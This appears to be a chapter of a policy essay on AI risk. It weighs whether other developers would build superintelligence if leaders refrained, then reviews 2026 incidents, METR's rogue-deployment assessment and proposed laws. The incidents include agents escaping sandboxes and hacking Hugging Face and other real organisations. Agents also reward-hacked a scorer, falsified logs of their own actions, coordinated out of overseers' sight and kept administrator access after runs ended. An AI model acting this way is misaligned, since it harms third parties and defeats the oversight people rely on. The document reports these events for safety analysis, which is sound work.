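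Real developers fall somewhere between deciding independently and deciding unanimously. They decide more independently if they work under different laws, keep their plans secret from one another, and have directors who disagree about the danger, and more alike if they answer to the same regulator, depend on the same chip suppliers, or have all just watched the same accident. If three American developers always decided together, and three Chinese developers did too, there would be only two independent decisions, and the chance that somebody went ahead would be 19% over one year and 47% over three.

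It isn't always safer for developers to decide alike, though. The table holds each developer's chance of going ahead at 10% a year, but a race can both link their decisions and raise that chance. If fear of one another raised the shared chance to 40% a year, the probability that somebody would go ahead within three years would be 78%, nearly as high as for six developers deciding independently at 10%.

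### The unilateralist's curse

A superintelligence could get built even if every developer meant well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everybody. Any one of them can take an action that affects the rest, and each goes ahead if they estimate that its value is positive. Their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so no individual is biased. But if the action is harmful, the harm happens as soon as one agent overestimates its value enough to go ahead. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

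In the model, the true value is V\*, and each agent sees V\* plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the chance that at least one of N agents does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose that building a superintelligence has a true value of −1, and that developers estimate this value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging that building it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one developer builds it is about 50% with four developers and about 65% with six.

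In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Someone who says "if we don't, they will" could make the same mistake, correctly judging that rivals can make a discovery but overestimating how close they are to using it.

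Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should share their evidence and reasoning. If they can't, each should reason as though its own estimate were the highest in the group, because its decision matters only if all the others have decided against acting. In one version of the model, an agent acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. A developer who followed this advice would want much better evidence of safety than if nobody else could build the system.

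The curse is strongest for actions that are only moderately harmful. If the true value were −3 instead of −1, the chance that any of six agents would act would be less than 1%. Superintelligence is supposed to be about as harmful as anything could be, so the model supports the replacement claim only if people's errors about it are also very large, which they may well be. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes an enormous gap between distinguished scientists who think superintelligence could end humanity and others who dismiss the idea, so at least one group is badly wrong. He attributes the gap mainly to sincere differences in their assumptions, not to self-interest.

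The model also assumes that the errors are independent. AI developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they are more likely to be wrong together. Six developers may provide only two or three separate chances of a mistake. But self-interest makes it more likely that one of them will build a superintelligence, because the real developers stand to make a great deal of money.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to conformity as the remedy, noting that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favour it. Plenty of progress has come from people who went ahead while everyone else disapproved. This is a fair point about most inventions, but it is less reassuring about a mistake that kills everybody, because any historical record we can read comes from a world where no such mistake has happened.

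### Deliberate and careless builders

*How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) starts with people who want to do harm, unlike the builders discussed so far, who mean well but misjudge the danger. Its author, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop the methods behind today's AI, supposes that researchers have discovered how to make an AI system that could do catastrophic harm to humanity, and that the recipe is generally accessible. One or a few genocidal people would then be enough to cause the catastrophe. Such people are fairly rare at present and lack the means to do what they want, but a public recipe would give them the means if the hardware were also cheap enough. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge amounts of capital and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time.

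Such people exist. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse and then decided to bring it about. The cult had chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen thinks most groups like this have been less competent than Aum, and he worries that superintelligence would give them the competence they lack.

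Bengio also describes people who build a dangerous system without meaning to. An army preparing for cyberwar or a company competing fiercely for market share may find that its AI systems get stronger when given more autonomy. A system told to destroy an enemy's computer networks might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Bengio considers these scenarios broader and less well understood than deliberate destruction.

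Careless builders probably matter more to the replacement claim. A cult would have to wait until building a superintelligence was cheap. Armies and large companies can already afford to try, and they have obvious reasons to. Bengio says only that somebody could build a rogue AI, not that somebody will. He adds that even if researchers learned how to make a superintelligence safe, it isn't clear how they would get everyone else to follow their instructions.

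Nielsen thinks that research on safety could make this worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. It made ChatGPT polite enough to be an enormous commercial success, and that success helped to start the present race. The method works for any rater, so an intelligence agency can use it to train a model that does whatever the agency likes, without having to develop the method itself. Restrictions on a finished model are also easy to undo. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

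Another reason Nielsen expects safe systems to lose ground is that anyone can pursue a clear goal like "understand reality as deeply as possible", while people have to agree on restrictions and keep agreeing. He concludes that unless one organisation with an aligned superintelligence comes to dominate everyone else, other parties will also build superintelligences, and some of their aims will conflict.

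Nielsen's reasons for expecting more than one builder support the replacement claim but not the takeover claim. He is worried about the destructive power a superintelligence would give whoever, or whatever, controlled it, and he doesn't think the main question is whether it would escape human control. If a superintelligence followed a cult's instructions to help make a virus, that would be a catastrophe but not a takeover. Someone who rejected everything MIRI says about takeover could still accept Nielsen's reasons.

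### Running a finished model and building one

Esvelt's result is about altering a model that somebody else trained. So is one of Bengio's examples, in which any hacker can write harmful instructions for an open-source model. Altering a model costs a few hundred dollars, while training a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions, roughly a million times as much. Huge numbers of people can run or modify an open-weight model, but perhaps a dozen or so organisations can train one close to the best.

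Only those who could build a superintelligence themselves are relevant to the claim that others would build it if the first developers refrained. A cult can't download, steal or strip the safeguards from a system that nobody has built. The low cost of removing safeguards therefore doesn't show that restraint by the leading developers would fail. It matters once a single builder has published the parameters, because everyone with enough hardware could then run the system, whatever the other builders had decided.

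Access to a finished model helps developers build the next one. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers from a more capable model, which can save it a great deal of research. Distillation alone can't produce a superintelligence until there is one to copy from, but it can bring more developers close to the point where the next advance would produce one.

### How far behind the followers are

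How quickly other developers caught up with GPT-4 is a rough check on Yudkowsky's forecast of five actors in two years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The original version scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic and xAI had models scoring about 141 or 142 by the end of February 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had very nearly matched GPT-4o, a later and slightly stronger OpenAI model, by December 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Google and Alibaba had passed GPT-4 by July 2025 at the latest. Five other developers therefore caught up within 28 months, close to the pace Yudkowsky predicted for a far more dangerous capability.

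The companies at the front are now much closer together than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta at about 159, 157, 156 and 155. Meta is the parent company of the laboratory that Yudkowsky singled out. Frontier scores have been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the four points between OpenAI and Meta amount to three to four months of progress. The margins of error are wider than some of these gaps. The scores also leave out unreleased models such as Mythos Preview, so one company may have had a larger lead. Still, if any one of the four had stopped, at least two others could probably have taken its place within months.

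If all four stopped together, perhaps because one American law applied to all of them, the next builders would probably be Chinese. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so comparisons between open and closed models give a rough idea of the delay. They have come out as follows:

- In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. By May 2026 its estimate for the year so far was four.
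- A calculation by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, with a different index, gave 3.4 months in June. The best open model then scored 51, while the best closed model of all scored 60.
- For cyber capabilities, the British government's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
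- In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. A month earlier, on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, it had been about seven.

The longer lags in hacking matter because hacking would help a system take over. Even so, seven months isn't long. By SemiAnalysis's measure, open models took until July 2024 to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in early 2023.

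These figures don't quite test the replacement claim, because in every case the leaders were selling their models, and followers could study them, copy their answers and see that such models were possible. If a leader stopped just short of superintelligence and kept its methods secret, its followers would have to work out the remaining steps on their own. That would probably take them longer than four months, and possibly much longer.

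How much longer depends on how heavily the followers rely on the leaders. Epoch AI tried to measure this by comparing what companies spend on experiments with what they spend on final training runs, since a company that can learn from others should need fewer experiments. The figures for MiniMax, a Chinese developer, fitted this idea, but those for its competitor Z.ai didn't, and Epoch called the evidence inconclusive because it had only three data points. Better evidence comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which reports that Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. According to an unnamed source, the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation at American companies, which suggests that at least one serious follower slows down when the leaders stop it from copying.

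### What it costs to catch up

The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in hardware and energy. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 and took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, one fifth as many. Epoch AI also finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or almost threefold over the period between the two models. One fifth of the computation at about a third of the price comes to about one fifteenth of the cost, or less than $3 million.

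That figure is rough. It covers the final training run and leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. It also assumes that DeepSeek paid average prices for average chips. But V3.2 is much better than GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 should have cost even less.

Frontier AI is getting more expensive to develop. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year and the cost 3.5-fold. Its November 2026 collection, *The finances of AI*, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch's database to chart the cost of the most expensive known training run, and finds that it has grown only about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. A 3.5-fold annual rise would have produced roughly a sixtyfold increase. The most likely explanation for the gap is that leading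 companies now rarely disclose how much computation they use, so the most expensive runs may be missing from the chart.

The cost of being first is rising, while the cost of repeating what someone did a few years ago is falling. If the first superintelligence needs a training run near the limit of what anyone can afford, only the few richest developers will be able to build it at first. The cost will then start to fall for everyone else.

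Suppose building a superintelligence would cost $10 billion. The comparison between GPT-4 and V3.2 implies that the cost falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. At that rate, the same system would cost about $500 million after three years and $70 million after five. This falling cost is what Yudkowsky means by a time limit. The developers who could pay $10 billion might all refrain, but many more could pay $70 million, and some of them would never have been part of the agreement.

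### Policing the chips

One objection to the replacement claim is that governments can police chips and capital much more easily than ideas. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest sites use nearly a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Nobody could build one in secret, and very few organisations could pay for one. A government that controlled the chips could stop most would-be builders without suppressing any research.

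The United States recently tried something similar, though its aim was to limit China's military and civilian AI rather than to prevent a superintelligence. Chinese developers had been getting round American export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it counts linked data centres as one. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence. Because officials feared that chips would be diverted, the rule also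 extends licensing to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

The same rule formally abolished an export classification for certain model weights, or trained parameters, which was part of a wider regulation the government had already stopped enforcing. American policy now makes it harder for Chinese companies to train models and has dropped a control on giving them finished ones. Those priorities make sense only if building is what matters.

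The first reported effects are delays. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. The Business Times reported that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes companies that are losing foreign chips and the output of American models, both of which they had long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models might trail their competitors by up to nine months.

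These are mostly forecasts, and the ones about Moonshot and Z.ai come from anonymous sources. If they are roughly right, the objection has some force, because a single rule applied through a few suppliers can slow several of the world's most capable followers. But nobody in these reports expects the Chinese companies to stop. Z.ai has already released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design, and says it performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

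Falling costs also weaken any fixed limit on hardware. The American rule applies above a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of chip speed. An H100 rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them, or about one two-thousandth of Colossus 2. In a little over five months, 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a training run, could do as much computation as went into DeepSeek-V3.2. A customer who stayed just below the threshold could therefore train a model well beyond GPT-4, the best in the world in 2023. Regulators would have to lower the threshold every year to keep any particular ability out of reach.

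A supporter of policing can answer that restraint by the leading developers would slow the fall in training costs. These developers publish some of the methods that make training cheaper, sell the models that others distil, and pay for each new generation of chips. If they stopped, followers would have less to copy and chip-makers would have less reason to hurry. Yudkowsky's forecast extrapolates from a world in which everyone is racing, so it may be too pessimistic if the richest developers drop out.

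Whether a delay is enough depends on how long it has to last. One company stopping alone might delay superintelligence by a few months, while all the leading developers stopping together, with strict controls on chips, might delay it by several years. In TIME, Yudkowsky suggested that solving alignment could take thirty years or more. If costs kept falling by a factor of 2.7 a year, a $10 billion system would cost about $500,000 after only ten years. The trend would probably slow before then, but hardware controls would still have to extend well beyond giant data centres unless research on better algorithms also slowed.

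## What unreleased systems have done

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can test whether one would take control without being deployed. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that much weaker systems had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The worst incident that OpenAI has found involving its own models took place in July.

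### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the model gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each working on one task. The agents that caused most of the trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

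The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got around the controls, set up a message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says in a technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Over the following week, agents took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

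OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board during a training run, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 5 July OpenAI took a shared service offline because agents had overloaded and compromised it. OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed testing two days later. The people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

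Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, and by 23 July it had shut down the whole family of research models and locked away their parameters.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

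### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spend six days investigating at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

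Within hours, the agents found a shortcut that gave them the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had got the flag in the intended way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

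Researchers call such behavior reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Models have done it for years, but METR's investigators had not seen it on this scale. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the other agents.

At least 20% of the agents that METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. METR saw only small attempts, though it can't rule out having missed larger ones. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But human investigators rely on the same records, and METR's researchers found falsified entries in the ones they were reading.

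Agents often recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined in anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent told it to. A few refused, including one that wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't" in its reasoning.

OpenAI chose which dates METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the text notes any important removals. The investigators couldn't run the main research model themselves. They also had far too many records to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

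### OpenAI's two halts to training

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. At the end of August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it was also tightening its safeguards because of what its next model, Astra, might be able to do.

Despite the improvements, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Less than a week later, OpenAI again halted training of its latest models and looked for further ways to improve its security, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

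Sources give two accounts of what prompted this second halt. TechSpot writes that OpenAI linked it to the escape on 20 September in its incident report. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed some incidents from the summer. In one, agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

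OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again. It has been less open about some other cases. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks.

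The halts are some evidence that a leading developer will stop for safety reasons, even at what OpenAI called "significant cost". But both came after a system had got out, and the first lasted only two weeks for all but the largest runs.

### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own tests. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had ended in break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

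In all four, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a flag. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake. So Claude didn't have to escape from anything, and it attacked real organisations that it came across while looking for the flag. The three incidents that Anthropic has studied most closely went as follows:

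- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems ran it, and through one of them Claude got into a security company's computers. The library's own defences removed the package after about an hour.
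- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then realised that the company had nothing to do with the test and stopped.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. The victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

In July Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since Claude believed it was in a simulation. It changed its mind in a longer assessment published in September (Anthropic 2026). Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what the model did until that evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about possible harm. Anthropic also regretted relying so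 heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The research model may have stopped only by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion, that the environment was simulated.

The findings were otherwise milder than those about OpenAI's agents. Each run involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned task. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to hide what had happened.

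A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a larger group of less serious cases. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its browsing. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

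In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it had seen someone matching the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields on the site blank.

OpenAI disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by other organisations. In one of those tests, the British government's AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on to make conditions more realistic.

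### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

These incidents came to light because something went wrong, but METR had tried to assess the danger in advance. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This is a kind of unintentional deployment that the agents themselves bring about.

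Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's chain of thought, and told it a good deal about how staff used and monitored AI. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones, and drew on an exercise in which a red team worked inside Anthropic. It sorted the evidence by what harmful actions agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed.

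METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents didn't have the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a company that investigated properly could probably have shut one down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

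METR acknowledges that any company could have dropped out without the public knowing, at any time before approving the use of its information. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that weren't central and that it couldn't firmly defend, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. These compromises would mostly make the report milder, so they give more reason to doubt the reassuring part of its conclusion than the worrying part.

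The Hugging Face incident took place about four months after METR's assessment. It wasn't quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the runs and knew they were running, though it didn't know what the agents were doing. But some of the agents' access outlasted the runs that had obtained it. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of a system. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and had to rebuild the compromised cluster. That roughly fits METR's description of something that agents could start but couldn't defend once people looked for it.

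### Had the agents gone rogue?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, did not think OpenAI's agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He thought the agent had cheated on a test and that OpenAI had been slightly reckless to let it get so far.

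Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in the same article that hacking another company was obviously not an acceptable way to do the task. He was willing to call the agent rogue, as long as the word meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and didn't imply malicious goals. Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He grants that OpenAI had removed some guardrails and may have set up the test badly, but thinks people who call this anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

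The best answer to Woodward is evidence he didn't have. Scientific American published his comments on 22 July, five weeks before METR's findings, when public accounts still described one agent stealing the answers to its test. There were in fact hundreds of agents, and many already had the answers. "It was asked to do something, and it did it" is a poor description of an agent that gives up its own task to help the others cheat. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their tasks altogether and were collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

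This is a small example of the resource-seeking that Carlsmith predicted. Mythos 5 did something similar on its own when it looked for money to get past an obstacle in its task. Both cases started from an ordinary assignment, so a system doesn't need a long-term goal of its own to start acquiring things that nobody meant it to have.

Woodward is still right on an important point, because the agents put all this effort into passing a test, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent trying to gain lasting power over people. The agents did little to hide from OpenAI's staff, who would have been the biggest threat to a system planning a takeover. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

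It is also true that all these systems were stopped, though their developers can't take much of the credit. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, ended their runs early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day, a week before OpenAI knew that it was involved. Anthropic's cases took even longer to come to light:

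| Case | When it began (2026) | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| Three other Claude models | April at the earliest | 24 July |

A system that did want lasting power could do a lot in that time. Developers are now watching more closely, so the delays should shorten. OpenAI responded to the September escape within days. But these agents were fairly easy to trace once somebody looked, because they had written down what they were doing and why.

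Ajeya Cotra, who invented the story of Magma and Alex, was one of METR's investigators. Speaking only for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She bases this impression on how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their plans were, and how hard they tried to deceive the scorer. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment going inside an AI company. At the end of August, she expected the leading models to be capable of this within about six months.

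She then imagines the agents recruiting newer models and weakening the company's monitoring while staff hand over more of their work, until the agents control the company and its future models. By then, governments and armies might depend entirely on the company's systems, so the agents could seize power over everyone else. Nobody in her scenario decides to deploy the rogue agents at the start, but people have deployed AI almost everywhere by the end.

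## Rules on building and rules on release

OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a law requiring approval before public release wouldn't have applied to it. A good enough test before deployment can prevent a catastrophe if a misaligned system can take over only once people deploy it. But if the system can take over from the laboratory, the test comes too late, and only limits on training and research would help.

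Suppose an approval rule prevents 80% of the catastrophes that would follow deployment and none of the others. The rule then removes 72% of the total danger if 90% of that danger comes after deployment, but only 8% if 10% does.

Carlsmith's argument also calls for more than a rule on public release, because he counts internal use as deployment. Many of the current proposals fall between release and training:

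| Proposal | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act | Public release | Bill before the US Congress |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use and release | In force |
| EU code of practice | Development and release | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Internal use and release | Revised bill before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use, release and growth in capabilities | Discussion draft |
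| OpenAI's proposed limits | Level of capability | Proposal to other developers |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Building a superintelligence | Announced in September, not law |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Building a superintelligence | Public statement without legal force |
| MIRI's international agreement | Training and research | Researchers' draft |

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to have a licence to release an advanced model, and independent organisations would assess the model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law.

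The usual argument for a rule on release is that it helps prevent misuse. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, wants the government to decide whether frontier models are safe to release, because they could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. He compares this to the checks that other products go through before they reach the public. A check at release suits that danger, since most people who might misuse a model can't use it until then. It offers much less protection against a model that misbehaves while its developer is testing it.

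Schiff has also supported earlier checks. In September, he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

### Rules for systems inside companies

California passed SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their own internal use of a model, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. They must also report serious incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

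SB 53 makes developers explain what they are doing, but it doesn't let the state refuse permission to train or use a model. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, during development as well as before launch. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it probably constrains developers less when no customer ever uses their model.

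The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a framework covering decisions about internal use, and to pay for an independent audit every year, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three serious bills in Congress, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

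They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Representative Sara Jacobs and two colleagues published an outline in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models hacked other companies.

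The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the victim could presumably sue, which gives developers a reason to secure their tests. Liability would not help against a takeover, because nobody would be able to collect damages afterward.

Testing a model before internal use can stop a misaligned model from getting the access that staff would give it. But the test happens after training, and evaluators have to run the model to do it. If the takeover claim is true of that model, it could manipulate them. Evaluators would do more good by finding problems in weaker models, provided someone then stopped the next training run.

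The bill may also be slow to take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures wouldn't apply until July 2028. Cotra forecasts that models could be capable of a determined rogue deployment by early 2027.

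### Limits on capability

The SAFE AI Act also has a provision that comes closer to a rule on building. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

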